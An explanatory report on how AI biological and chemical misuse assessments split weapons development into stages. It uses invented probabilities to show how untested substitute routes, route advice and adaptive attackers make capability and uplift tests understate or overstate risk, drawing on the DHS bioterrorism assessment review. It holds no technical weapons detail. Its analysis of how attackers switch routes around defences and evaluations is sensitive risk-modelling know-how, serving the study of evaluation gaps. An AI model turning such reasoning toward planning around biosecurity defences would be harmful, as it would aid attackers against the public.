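# How AI biological and chemical misuse assessments account for alternative agents and routes

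## How misuse assessments divide weapons development into stages

A biological or chemical misuse assessment examines whether an AI system could help someone make and use a weapon. Companies that build the most capable general-purpose models run these assessments, often with outside biosecurity specialists, and some government institutes run their own. In this report, "agent" means the organism, toxin or chemical used in a weapon, and "AI agent" means software that acts on its own. Assessors cannot carry out a whole attack as a test, so they divide weapons development into stages, such as acquisition or release, and test the system on some of them.

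Dividing weapons development into stages can lead assessors to miss risks, because there may be more than one way to complete a stage. An attacker who finds one method hard can try another or switch to a different agent. If assessors test only one familiar method for each stage, they may judge a system safe even though it gives substantial help with other methods or agents.

### Capability evaluations, threat models and uplift

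Capability evaluations test what a model can do. An issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, sorts biological capability evaluations by subject and by method. The subjects range from general scientific knowledge to the automation of laboratory work, and the brief sets out a sequence of stages for only one of them, hazardous biological knowledge. The methods include benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that assessors can repeat on different models. In red-team exercises, people play the attacker and probe the model in a live exchange. Controlled studies compare people who have the model with people who have only other resources, such as internet search.

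A score on any of these tests means little without a threat model, which is a description of who might cause harm, by what pathway and with what result. A pathway is the complete sequence from first plan to use. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* that assessing whether a model raises biological risk requires both a sound threat model and a robust way to test it. Most of the work they reviewed dealt with one of two threat models: chatbots that make information and planning more accessible, and specialised biological software that helps design harmful agents. They found no empirical study that connected access to information with the later stages of an attack, and they called for analysis of the whole pathway.

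Their reassuring conclusion about 2024 models is now dated, though the criticism of method still largely applies. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, controlled studies and new benchmarks suggest that AI systems can give substantially more help with weapons development than the internet alone, but larger studies still have to confirm this.

Uplift is the improvement in a person's performance with an AI system over a stated baseline. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the extra ability that a non-expert gains from the model over public tools alone. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists uplift studies and practical thresholds for unacceptable risk among its priorities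 for biological and chemical security.

Researchers who study productivity use "uplift" for any gain in human performance, harmful or not, which causes some confusion. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) therefore recommends that authors drop the label "human uplift study" and name the AI system, the outcome, the population and the comparison instead. In weapons assessments, the outcome deserves the closest reading of the four because its definition can include an unstated choice of route. For example, a study might ask both groups to plan a stage by route A and have graders compare the plans. If the model's most useful contribution would have been to suggest route B, the study would not capture it.

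### Why assessors test parts

Cost is one reason assessments examine stages of weapons development separately. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, comprehensive studies of AI's effect on actual weapons development are rare, expensive, and constrained by law and ethics. The report adds that chemical risks have been tested less than biological ones, and that evaluations generally examine single tools, while a real project might combine several AI systems. It describes as unclear whether the results overstate or understate the risk.

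Another reason is information hazard, the risk that publishing or passing on true information helps someone cause harm. An early and influential example is OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), which studied whether GPT-4, a large language model (LLM), gave people better access to dangerous information than the internet did. Specialists at the consultancy Gryphon Scientific wrote five research tasks, one for each stage in OpenAI's scheme, and 100 participants answered all five in writing. OpenAI had each task cover a different process and a different agent so that nobody could combine the answers into a plan for any one weapon. It also limited the number of participants, because every repetition of the study would expose a new group to the material.

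Measurement was another reason to use separate tasks. They let graders work from rubrics with correct answers, which an open-ended exercise would not have allowed, and let OpenAI see at which stages the model helped.

The five tasks cover five stages, but together they do not make up any single pathway. A reader who treats the five scores as evidence about one attack has to assume that help with a stage for one agent resembles help with the same stage for another. This assumption about substitutes (other agents or routes that would serve the same attacker's purpose) may well be roughly true, but the study could not check it because each stage had only one task.

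Using proxies relies on a similar assumption. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), an assessment under Meta's risk framework, includes private tests on workflows that map directly to harmful biological agents or to "intentional proxies of those agents". A proxy makes the test safer, but its value depends on how closely the harmless work resembles the harmful work at that stage. The report acknowledges that its test suite concentrates on knowledge and experimental design and does not cover every capability that could matter in real use.

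### Four published divisions

OpenAI's five stages have become a common starting point. The Frontier Model Forum cites them, along with similar diagrams from two other groups, as a source for its own list. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) derives a six-stage chain from them as part of a search for a common standard for comparing the companies' danger thresholds. The scheme in *Anticipating Biological Risk* (Batalis, 2024), written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, is instead meant to show policymakers where they could intervene, and it covers laboratory accidents as well as deliberate attacks.

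| Scheme | Parts | What it merges or splits | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation, release | Separates producing the agent in quantity (magnification) from preparing it for use (formulation) | Design of novel agents; a separate stage for evading defences |
| Frontier Model Forum | Ideation, design, acquisition, build, release, amplify | Merges magnification and formulation into "build"; gives design its own stage; adds "amplify" for efforts to enlarge an attack's social effects | A separate stage for evasion, part of which falls under acquisition |
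| Batalis (CSET) | Two phases: planning and design, then physical execution | Puts production and weaponization into one step of physical handling; makes biological design an optional part of planning | Chemical weapons other than toxins; a separate step for evasion |
| Anterola and colleagues | Ideation, acquisition, enhancement, formulation, delivery, evasion | Gives modification of the agent (enhancement) and evasion their own stages | A separate stage for production in quantity |

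Some of these differences are only in how finely the schemes divide development. For example, an assessor can translate with little loss between a scheme that separates magnification and formulation and one that combines them.

Enhancement is a harder case. Anterola and colleagues include it among the stages that an attacker must complete. Yet the scenario they match to the companies' lower thresholds has a novice working with a known agent from published literature, and it is not obvious why the novice would need to enhance it. Batalis treats design as optional, and OpenAI tested help with known threats only. A model's poor score on enhancement would therefore count as an obstacle to the attack under one scheme but be irrelevant under another.

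Anterola and colleagues place evasion last, but they include in it getting past the screening of DNA orders, which an attacker would face during acquisition. Evasion therefore seems to be a difficulty that arises at several points rather than a final step. Batalis warns that the sequence is a simplification, since steps can repeat, run backwards or come in a different order, and that no single brief can cover every scenario.

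The boundary between the two CSET phases is also useful because it separates planning from physical work, and much of the testing stops there. For example, participants in OpenAI's testing wrote answers but did not build anything. OpenAI stressed that information alone is not enough to make a weapon.

### Stage coverage and route coverage

Stage coverage is the share of stages that an assessment tests, so it depends on which list of stages one uses. Gupta and colleagues advise assessors to write out the full threat chain before a study begins, and their own chain for chemical and biological weapons has eight elements. The researchers chose the first three (type of weapon, agent and target) and gave them to the participants, who planned the other five. The study therefore covered five of the eight stages, but its coverage would be complete if the list started at acquisition.

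Current tests leave gaps in the chain of stages described by Anterola and colleagues. Most effort has gone into ideation and parts of enhancement, while formulation and delivery have no agreed AI-specific tests. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, also found that many benchmark tasks are no longer informative and that recent gains cluster in the difficult ones. If a stage's only benchmark no longer distinguishes between models, the stage still counts as tested, but running that benchmark again would add little information.

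A route is one way of completing a stage, and route coverage is the share of the stages' plausible routes that an assessment tests. The grid below is an invented example. Its letters don't stand for real methods, and route A at one stage has no special connection to route A at the next.

| Stage | Route A | Route B | Route C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tested | Untested | Untested |
| 2 | Tested | Untested | No such route |
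| 3 | Tested | No such route | No such route |
| 4 | Tested | Untested | Untested |
| 5 | Tested | Untested | No such route |

The assessors have tested all five stages here, but only five of the eleven routes. If any route can follow any route from the previous stage, the grid contains 3 × 2 × 1 × 3 × 2 = 36 pathways. Only one of them, the row of As, has had all its routes tested. This is the canonical pathway, the one an assessment takes as its standard case. A summary that reported "all five stages tested" would be accurate, but readers could not infer from it that there are 35 other pathways.

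Pathways share routes, so testing them all takes fewer tests than the number of pathways suggests. Two more tests, on route B at stage 2 and route B at stage 5, would raise the number of pathways with every route tested from one to four. Eleven tests would cover all 36. But this works only if the result at one stage doesn't depend on what the attacker did earlier, and Batalis gives a reason to doubt that it does. Bacteria, viruses, fungi and toxins each require their own materials and techniques, so the choice of agent changes which routes are open later and how hard they are. Some of the 36 pathways would not exist in practice, and others would be harder or easier than separate tests suggest.

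A real assessment also has no agreed figure to use in place of the eleven. Someone has to decide which routes are plausible, and publishing a detailed list would itself create an information hazard. The Frontier Model Forum notes in a July 2026 issue brief that AI agents able to run several biological software tools together may open new pathways. An assessment that covers the routes well one year could therefore cover them less well the next, even if its tests stay the same.

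### Stages with one way through and stages with several

Stage 3 in the grid has only one route, so a test of that route bears on all 36 pathways. If the model gives no help with that route, it gives no help with the stage, whatever the attacker does at the other stages.

When a stage has several routes, success on one is enough to show that the stage is passable. If testers find that people with the model can complete stage 4 by route A, the difficulty of routes B and C doesn't change that result. But if people fail on route A, the failure is evidence only about that route, and the stage may still be easy by another. An assessor who wants to rule out a danger needs an upper limit on what an attacker could do, which a test of one route doesn't provide.

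Uplift complicates the assessment further because it is a difference in ability, not a level of ability. A model might help a great deal with route A at a stage where an attacker could already manage route B without AI. The measured uplift on route A would then be large, even though the attacker gained little overall. A test on a single route can therefore overstate or understate the attacker's real gain, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

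Anterola and colleagues build this distinction into their chain. They treat acquisition and delivery as stages where one route can substitute for another, and the rest as chokepoints. They warn that a risk model that includes only one route at each of those two stages will understate an attacker's chances of success (the next section gives the calculation). They acknowledge that the classification is a contested expert judgment and probably depends on the attacker's skill. This seems right, because a route that a trained team regards as a real alternative may not be usable by a beginner, so the same stage could be a chokepoint in one threat model but not in another.

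A result on one pathway carries over to the others by definition if it concerns a true chokepoint. Elsewhere, whether it carries over depends largely on the kind of help the model gives. General skill, such as finding out why an experiment failed, should transfer between routes fairly well, while a fact about one agent may be useless for another. Assessors would need results from at least two routes through the same stage to tell which kind of help the model is giving.

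## Calculating risk when a stage can be passed by more than one route

Test results on separate routes have to be combined to estimate risk. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the AI governance research centre GovAI, starts from the problem that companies regularly test their models for biological abilities an attacker could misuse, but a concerning result does not show how much the overall risk of an attack has risen.

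Anterola and colleagues propose a way to do the combining for biological weapons. Because their model allows some stages several routes, one can use it to work out how much the answer changes when an assessor leaves a route out. It begins with the formula

Risk = N × P × H

where N is the number of attacks that people attempt each year, P is the probability that an attempt gets through every stage, and H is the expected number of casualties from a successful attack. For biology they put no numbers on N or H and develop only P, the term that AI assistance affects most directly. They don't publish probabilities for the biological stages either, so the figures in the biological examples that follow are invented.

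### Multiplying the stages

An attacker who has to pass every stage succeeds with probability

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

Each p is a conditional probability, the chance that an attacker who has passed all the earlier stages will pass that one. If four stages have probabilities of 0.8, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, then of 10,000 attempts, 8,000 would pass stage 1, 800 would also pass stage 2, 240 would also pass stage 3 and 48 would pass all four. P is therefore 48 in 10,000, or 0.0048.

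Help at one stage raises P by the same factor as it raises that stage's probability. If a model made stage 1 certain, P would rise only to 0.006. If it raised stage 2 from 0.1 to 0.3, P would triple to 0.0144. Anterola and colleagues find this cautiously reassuring, because even very large help with planning may barely change P as long as the stages that need physical work or hands-on skill stay hard. They consider this reassurance temporary because they expect laboratory automation and biological design software to make those stages easier.

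The probability of passing each stage should be conditional on having passed the earlier ones, which can make a large difference to the result. If one attacker in five is skilled and passes each of two stages half the time, while the other four always fail, testing the whole group would give a success rate of 0.1 at each stage. Multiplying the two rates gives 0.01. The true figure is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05, five times higher, because everyone who reaches stage 2 is skilled and their chance of passing it is 0.5.

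Anterola and colleagues estimate the probabilities separately for each tier of attacker, from a novice with basic scientific training up to a state programme. Multiplying the stage probabilities gives the exact overall probability, even when the stages are not independent, provided each probability is conditional on having passed the earlier stages. These conditional probabilities are harder to obtain, because a test that recruits new participants for every stage does not measure how people who passed the earlier stages would perform.

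### Adding routes to a stage

For acquisition and delivery, the two stages where they think one route can replace another, Anterola and colleagues use a different formula:

p(stage) = 1 − ∏(1 − pᵣ)

Here pᵣ is the probability of success by route r, and ∏ means the product of the bracketed terms for all the routes. An attacker fails the stage only if every route fails, so the probability of passing it is 1 minus the product of the routes' failure probabilities.

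Suppose stage 2 in the example has three independent routes, each with a 0.1 probability of success. All three fail with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, so the attacker passes the stage with probability 0.271. P becomes 0.8 × 0.271 × 0.3 × 0.2, or about 0.013. This is 2.7 times the single-route figure, even though neither extra route is easier than the one the assessor tested.

The effects of substitutes at different stages compound. If stage 4 also has two routes, each with a probability of 0.2, its probability rises to 0.36 and P rises to about 0.023, nearly five times the original. If the other three stages keep their original values, P can't exceed 0.048, however many routes stage 2 has.

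This is the arithmetic behind Anterola and colleagues' warning about single-route models. They call the single-route figure a lower bound to the extent that the routes are substitutes, since adding a route with any chance of success can only raise the formula's result.

The same reasoning applies to routes that nobody has listed. Anterola and colleagues take their general method from *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), which developed it mainly on cyberattacks. Murray and colleagues note that such formulas normally include a "leak" term, which allows for success by a path the model leaves out. They accept that the term is important and that their own lists are incomplete, but set it to zero for simplicity. The biological formula has no such term either. A leak of 0.1 would raise the probability of passing the three-route stage from 0.271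 to about 0.344. Any particular value seems hard to justify, but zero is probably too low.

Assessors can avoid listing routes by asking experts for the probability of passing the whole stage. According to Murray and colleagues, splitting a stage into pathways will inevitably miss possibilities that an expert might have allowed for in an overall judgment. Experts who estimate narrow parts may also picture different mechanisms, so that their combined estimates don't describe a coherent attack. However, narrower parts are easier to match to tests and show where the risk comes from. Murray and colleagues advise against splitting when choosing the parts would introduce more error than leaving the experts to consider all the pathways themselves.

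An overall judgment still has to draw on test results. In Murray and colleagues' procedure, experts see a benchmark task and estimate an attacker's chance of success with a model that can reliably solve that task but nothing harder. They repeat this for about five levels of difficulty. The procedure encourages them to infer what else such a model could do rather than dwell on the skills the task tests. If the benchmark covers only route A, the experts have to guess how much the model would help with route B. The final number includes that guess, but readers can't see it unless the experts write it down.

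### Uplift on an untested route

The examples so far have concerned the level of risk, but assessments of AI systems usually measure uplift. Omitting a route can distort an estimate of uplift more than an estimate of risk level. Suppose a stage has two independent routes, and assessors test only route A.

| | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Route A (tested) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Route B (untested) | 0.05 | 0.30 |
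| Whole stage | 0.145 | 0.37 |

The test would correctly show no change, because the model gives no help with route A, but the attacker's chance of passing the stage has risen by a factor of about 2.6. If the other stages are unchanged, P rises by the same factor. Adding participants or improving the grading would only make the assessors more certain that the model gives no help with route A.

The formula also implies that raising one route's chance of success raises the stage's chance by that increase times the probability that all the other routes fail. In the table, route B's chance rises by 0.25 and route A fails with probability 0.9, so the stage's chance rises by 0.225.

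The formula can also show how much a test might overstate the attacker's gain. Suppose the model raises the probability of success by route A, the one tested, from 0.05 to 0.30, but attackers could already pass the stage by route B with probability 0.9. The test would show a sixfold improvement, while the probability of passing the stage by either route would rise only from 0.905 to 0.93. To recognise a false alarm like this, an assessor needs at least a rough idea of how hard the other routes are without AI.

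### Advice about which route to take

A model can also help without making any route easier, by telling the attacker which one to choose. Suppose an attacker can make only one attempt at a stage. Route A succeeds with probability 0.02 and route B with probability 0.10. Route A is better known, so 80 per cent of attackers choose it, and their average success rate is

0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.036

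Now suppose a model points them to route B, and the split becomes 10 per cent to 90 per cent. The average rises to

0.1 × 0.02 + 0.9 × 0.10 = 0.092

Success has gone up about 2.6 times, though neither route has become easier. An assessor who assigned some participants to route A and others to route B would find no uplift on either, so testing every route would still miss the effect. A study can measure it only if participants are free to choose their route, and human trials differ in whether they allow this.

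The formula for substitutable routes also misses the effect of the advice. It describes an attacker who tries both routes, so with these success rates it gives 1 − 0.98 × 0.90 = 0.118 both before and after the advice. An assessor who used it would overestimate the chance of success in both cases and put the uplift from the advice at zero.

The example also shows that a single-route figure is not always a lower bound. It is one for attackers who try every route or pick the best one, but not for attackers who often pick badly. Testing only route B would give a 0.10 chance of passing the stage. Attackers in the example average 0.036 without advice, so 0.10 is far too high as a baseline, though it is about right once the model has steered people to route B.

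Theoretical work on terrorism supports the idea that information changes choices. *Targeting by Transnational Terrorist Groups* (2010) models groups that choose between possible attacks with imperfect information about the cost of each. The parameter λ represents how much they know. When λ is close to zero, groups are about equally likely to choose any option. When it is large, they are much more likely to choose the option with the lowest cost. At a λ of 0.1, a group is about 2.7 times less likely to choose an option that costs 10 units more than another. For the chances of choosing two options to be split 10 to 90, their costs would have to differ by about 22 units.

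That model concerns the planning of attacks across countries, not the choice of a weapon, and it is theoretical, with no data on AI advice. It also starts with groups that know nothing, which would divide evenly between two options. With the success rates from the invented example, an even split gives an average of 0.06. The example's 80 to 20 split requires some initial preference, such as for a route that is harder but well known. The size of the effect depends on whether real attackers start out with such a preference, which is an empirical question.

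Advice can also be wrong. If attackers divided evenly at first and a model sent 90 per cent of them to route A, their average success would fall from 0.06 to 0.028. Good advice alone can't raise the average above the success rate of the best available route, but a model that also helps with the route it recommends can.

### When attackers can't try everything

The formula for substitutable routes assumes, among other things, that the routes fail independently, which may not be true for a real attacker. In the earlier example, one attacker in five is skilled. If a skilled attacker has a 0.5 probability of success on each of three routes and everyone else has none, the average on each route is still 0.1. But the chance of passing the stage is 0.2 × (1 − 0.5³) = 0.175, rather than the 0.271 the formula gives, because an unskilled attacker who fails on one route will fail on the others too. If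 one missing skill or one defence decided the outcome on all three routes, the chance would fall to 0.1, the same as with a single route.

Murray and colleagues account for a shared cause, such as the attacker's skill, by adding it to the model as a separate factor. Separate estimates for each tier of attacker also account for some shared causes, but not all, since within a tier two routes can still depend on the same skill or meet the same defence.

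Another condition is that the attacker can keep trying after a failure. Failed attempts use up time and money and may attract attention. If each of three routes has a 0.1 chance of success, and each failure has an even chance of ending the whole project, the probability of passing the stage is 0.1 + 0.045 + 0.020, or about 0.165. Murray and colleagues use a separate rule, the "CHOICE" gate, when taking one route rules out the others. In their example, an intruder has two ways to take data out of a network but can't switch after choosing one, because of the risk of exposure.

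What the attacker learns along the way also matters. *Quantitative analysis of attack-fault trees via Markov decision processes* (2024) covers systems that can fail on their own or under attack, and compares an attacker who must choose before seeing any failures with one who sees them and then decides. In its two-component example, the first attacker has three strategies and the second has many more. In weapons development, the relevant failures would be the attacker's own. Someone who can't tell that route A has failed won't switch to route B, so a model that helped people recognise a failure early would bring them closer to the attacker in the formula. A test that stopped at the first failed route would not record this help.

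Multiplying stage figures also assumes that any route at one stage can lead into any route at the next. For example, suppose there are two stages with two routes each, and every route has a probability of 0.5.

| What the attacker can do | Calculation | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|
| Try both routes at each stage, in any combination | 0.75 × 0.75 | 0.5625 |
| Try both pathways, but only A followed by A or B followed by B | 1 − 0.75 × 0.75 | 0.4375 |
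| Make one attempt along one pathway | 0.5 × 0.5 | 0.25 |

The figure 0.75 is the chance of passing a stage in the top row, but the chance of failing along a whole pathway in the middle row. All three rows use the same route probabilities, yet their answers differ by a factor of more than two. Test results for each route are therefore not enough to choose between the answers without also knowing which routes fit together and how many attempts the attacker can make.

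When routes can be combined freely, applying the formula to the four possible pathways overstates the probability, because the pathways share routes and so tend to fail together. With a probability of 0.25 for each pathway, the formula gives 1 − 0.75⁴, or about 0.684, which is too high. Murray and colleagues specify that where paths share steps, one should calculate the shared steps directly.

An assessment can also overstate the risk when a route through one stage can't be combined with every route through the next. Suppose pathway A has a 0.5 probability of success at stage 1 and 0.1 at stage 2, while pathway B has 0.1 and then 0.5. Each pathway succeeds with probability 0.05, and an attacker who can try both succeeds with probability 0.0975. Assessors who tested pathway A at stage 1 and pathway B at stage 2 would multiply 0.5 by 0.5 and get 0.25, even though no pathway combines those two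 stages. Multiplying the stage results from OpenAI's early study would cause the same problem, because the study used a different agent for each of its five tasks.

Murray and colleagues avoid part of the difficulty by dividing a field of risk into separate scenarios, each with its own model, and by trying not to include steps whose outcome would send the attacker down a different path. In biology, this would mean separate chains for agents that need different materials and techniques. A single chain with several routes at some stages is more compact, but it is accurate only if those routes lead to the same later stages with the same chances of success.

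### What the biological model leaves open

Anterola and colleagues leave open whether acquisition and delivery have enough substitutes, which is contested, and whether experts' estimates for each stage would capture the dependence between stages. In the four-stage example, P depends on the answer to the first question. It would be 0.0048 for a novice who could use only one of the three routes at stage 2, and 0.013 for a trained team that could use all three, even if the team were no better at any single route.

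Successful attacks with sophisticated biological weapons have been so rare in modern times that Anterola and colleagues put the base rate at effectively zero. They currently can't observe N, P or H, and they have no outcomes against which to check the model. Its numbers would therefore be structured expert opinion. A careful panel could make that opinion more consistent and attach ranges to it, but could not confirm it.

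For this reason the model yields no usable threshold for biological risk, but Anterola and colleagues describe what one would look like. Experts would estimate the uplift at each stage as a range, and a computer would draw values from those ranges many times to produce a distribution for the increase in P. The threshold would be met if the increase at the 90th percentile of the simulations exceeded a preset level, such as a doubling. Only uplift concentrated at acquisition, formulation and delivery would count, since AI models already do well on the tests of planning.

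Two of those three stages have substitutable routes, so the result would depend heavily on which routes the experts considered. In the earlier example with the untested route B, P rose about 2.6 times, enough to exceed a doubling. Experts who considered only route A would have calculated no increase. The uncertainty ranges would not correct this, because they cover uncertainty about the listed routes but not the chance that the list is missing some.

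The experts' estimates don't exist yet. Anterola and colleagues also found no biological test that covers the whole chain, still separates stronger models from weaker ones and is widely accepted by researchers. They look to a group led by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI for a standard way to collect the estimates. In *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, the organisation commits to giving the European Union's AI Office threat models, benchmarks "for identified risk scenarios" and assessments of leading models. Whether this work fills the gap will depend partly on how many routes the scenarios include.

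Multiplying estimates for each stage can give a figure far from the measured result, as in Anterola and colleagues' work on cyberattacks. For one type of intrusion into a company network, they multiplied estimates for eight phases, taken from an earlier study of ransomware, and got 0.084. They also had results from a simulated corporate network, where Anthropic's model Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 6 of 10 attempts, a rate of 0.60. The two figures are meant to estimate the same quantity but differ about sevenfold.

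The borrowed estimates are for a different attack with different bottlenecks, which could explain some of the gap. But varying the two most doubtful phases only moved the product between about 0.05 and 0.12. Anterola and colleagues leave the gap as an open question and use the measured rate in their estimates of harm.

Even the measured rate covers only one way into the network, because the simulation fixes how the attacker enters so that results are comparable between AI models. The general threat model includes two ways to enter and combines them with the formula for substitutable routes. Biology has no comparable test of a whole attack, so errors in its stage estimates would be much harder to notice.

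### A model with one known pathway

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) takes a simpler approach, with a flowchart of one example scenario for each of the six kinds of AI risk it covers. In the biological scenario, a developer releases a biological design tool, and a malicious actor uses it to help design, produce and release an agent. The flowchart has no alternative routes and no probabilities.

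One pathway is enough for the paper's main purpose, which is to show where people could intervene, for instance by limiting what the tool can do or by reducing the severity of a pandemic. Chin says that each flowchart is only one scenario and that other plausible ones exist, and the paper is not an estimate of risk.

Chin also justifies treating AI mainly as help with steps on an existing pathway, on the grounds that nobody had yet credibly claimed that AI models were suggesting previously unknown pathways to biological weapons. The source is a November 2023 magazine article that was almost two years old when the paper appeared in August 2025, and models have improved greatly since then. There is still little public evidence that models are suggesting such pathways. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that new pathways could emerge but does not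 report that any have.

A larger weakness in Chin's reason is that a route can be well known to specialists but unknown to the attacker. In the example about advice, both routes could have been in the scientific literature for decades, and the model would only recommend one over the other. Claims about "previously unknown" pathways don't apply to that example, or to the one with the untested route B, where the model helps with an existing route that the assessors left out.

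Murray and colleagues admit that their choice of attacks to model favours historically common scenarios. They think this may be justified for the next 12 months because wholly new combinations probably make up a small part of the risk. That argument is plausible for new pathways over 12 months, but it doesn't cover known substitutes, which an attacker could use from the start.

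## The US bioterrorism risk assessment and attackers who change plans

One obvious remedy for missing routes is to list more of them. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) did this on a very large scale in a study of bioterrorism unrelated to AI. DHS classified the study, so most of what is public about it comes from a review that the department commissioned, the National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008). According to the review, DHS finished the first assessment in January 2006 and issued the report on it that October. The assessment's main product was a ranking of 28 biological agents by expected deaths, which officials could use to set priorities for biodefence.

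### How the event tree counted pathways

DHS used an event tree, a method it took from nuclear reactor safety. The tree starts from a single event and branches at each later event into possible outcomes, each with a conditional probability. A pathway is one sequence of branches from start to finish. Multiplying these probabilities along a pathway gives its overall probability, as with the stages in the previous section. Analysts then estimate the harm at the end of each pathway.

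The department's tree had 17 stages. Twelve represented attackers' choices, such as the target or the agent, and the other five represented chances to detect or stop the attack. Four possible attack frequencies, eight kinds of target, 28 agents and nine modes of dissemination already give 4 × 8 × 28 × 9 = 8,064 combinations. The National Research Council calculated that all 17 stages could produce as many as 1,003,290,624 pathways.

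Many pathways ended early, for instance because production failed or the authorities intervened. DHS also analysed each agent in its own tree. One tree had 1,184 pathways and the largest had 192,928. The analysts allowed for four modes of acquisition and three of production, so they included substitutes that a test of one canonical pathway leaves out.

Specialists supplied each probability as a range, and in theory each agent needed at least 5,448 probabilities. For each agent, a computer drew 500 sets of values from the ranges and calculated the resulting distribution of deaths. The analysts then combined the agents, weighting each by the probability that attackers would select it. According to the National Research Council, three of the 28 agents accounted for about 80 per cent of the total weight. The other 25 could add much to the overall risk only if attacks with them were much more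 likely to succeed or would do much more harm.

### Attackers' choices as random events

The National Research Council's main objection was that DHS had treated attackers' decisions as random events, with probabilities that experts set in advance. An event tree with fixed probabilities suits a reactor, where reinforcing a valve doesn't make the pump next to it more likely to fail, but an attacker who finds one route blocked may well take another. If scientists discovered that an agent was far more harmful than they had believed, DHS's estimate of deaths would change, but the probability that attackers chose that agent would not. The committee wanted the analysis to produce these probabilities. Experts could supply them at the start only if they had already thought through the attacker's whole decision, and the committee saw no evidence that they had.

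Alan Washburn, who wrote an appendix to the National Research Council review, noted that each probability was itself uncertain. The computer drew each one from a range, but the range was fixed. If experts thought that 60 to 80 per cent of attackers would choose route A, the computer would go on drawing from that range after someone had blocked route A.

The invented example below shows how much this can matter. Each attacker makes one attempt, by route A or route B, and the defender has a limited budget. In the fourth column, 70 per cent of attackers choose route A whatever the defender does. In the last column, attackers see the defence and choose the route more likely to succeed.

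| Defence | Success by route A | Success by route B | Average success, fixed choices | Success, attackers respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Whole budget on A | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.155 | 0.40 |
| Whole budget on B | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.365 | 0.50 |
| Budget split | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.285 | 0.30 |

The two columns are nearly the same when there is no defence. If the defender spends everything on route A, attackers with fixed choices succeed two-thirds less often, because most of them keep trying a route that hardly ever works. Attackers who respond move to route B and succeed 40 per cent of the time, so the same spending reduces their success by only a fifth. The best plan is to spend everything on route A if attackers' choices are fixed, but to split the money if attackers respond.

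Both calculations include the same two routes, so the number of routes can't explain the difference between them. If an analyst added routes C, D and E to the fixed model, the share of attackers assigned to route A would still stay the same after that route was blocked. A model represents substitution only if closing one route raises the share of attackers who take another. (The formula for alternative routes in the previous section avoids this particular error by assuming that attackers try every route.) A long list of tasks for testing AI models has the same limit if it doesn't describe how people choose between the routes.

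DHS made such shifts harder to see by reporting the agents' risks scaled to add up to 1. The National Research Council objected that cutting the harm from every agent to a third would not change any reported figure. Suppose that A and B in the table are agents that would do equal harm. If attackers' choices are fixed, blocking A raises B's share of the risk from 26 to 77 per cent, although nobody has switched to B and its contribution is still 0.12. If attackers all switched to B, its share would rise to 100 per cent. In both cases B appears more important, but the shares don't show how much of the original danger is left.

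### Models in which the attacker decides

The National Research Council proposed several replacements, of which a decision tree was the closest to the existing assessment. Analysts would keep probabilities for events outside the attacker's control, such as whether the authorities intervene, but assume that he takes the branch with the highest expected damage wherever he has a choice. They would solve the tree backwards, starting at the last choice. The highest expected damage among its branches becomes the value of reaching that point, and analysts use that value to settle the choice before it. The example has only one choice, so once the defender has blocked route A, analysts only have to compare 0.05 with 0.40.

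With a decision tree, analysts have to run the calculation again for each new defence. The committee's second proposal, an optimisation model, includes the defender's decision as well. The defender chooses a set of defences d that the budget allows. The attacker observes them and chooses an attack a. The defender then makes the best response m that the earlier spending has made possible. In symbols, the defender looks for

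min over d, max over a, min over m of [damage(d, a) − mitigation(d, a, m)]

where damage is the expected harm from attack a against defences d, and mitigation is the part of it that response m prevents. The last column of the table is this calculation without the response. For each defence, one takes the higher of the two success rates, and then chooses the defence for which that figure is lowest, which is 0.30. In the full model attackers have limited money and technology, so they can't switch to a route that is beyond them. They can also divide their effort between several attacks, and the proportions come out of the calculation.

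A third approach, based on game theory, repeats the contest many times with different random values for the damage and counts how often each choice is best. This helps when two routes are close substitutes. If the estimates for routes A and B are uncertain, B might be better in a third of the runs, whereas a single calculation with average values would show only A as the best route.

In all of these models, the attacker still chooses from a list that the analysts wrote. The committee also recommended red-team exercises as a fairly cheap way for decision makers to learn what they have overlooked. These exercises can reveal a route that isn't on the list, but the committee cautioned that they don't directly show how to divide spending between defences. The committee did not claim that any one of its proposed models would be adequate alone.

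The National Research Council also warned that some defences might only lead an adversary to modify the attack and achieve much the same result. The adversary could even abandon biological weapons, which the 2006 tree could not represent because all 28 of its agents were biological. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, pursued biological weapons in the early 1990s with no known deaths, then shifted more of its effort to chemical ones. On 20 March 1995 its members released a nerve agent on the Tokyo subway and killed 13 people, as Peter Bergen recounts in CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal on terrorism. This is a single case, and the change followed the group's own failures rather than a new defence. But it shows that a group can move between the two kinds of weapon, which an assessment limited to one kind would miss.

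### The department's reply

The committee recommended that nobody base decisions on the assessment until DHS had corrected its faults. In a technical review of the committee's draft, DHS (2008) called this a large and unjustified departure from the committee's interim report, which had found the method "adequate but incomplete". DHS admitted one mathematical error but said it did not affect the results.

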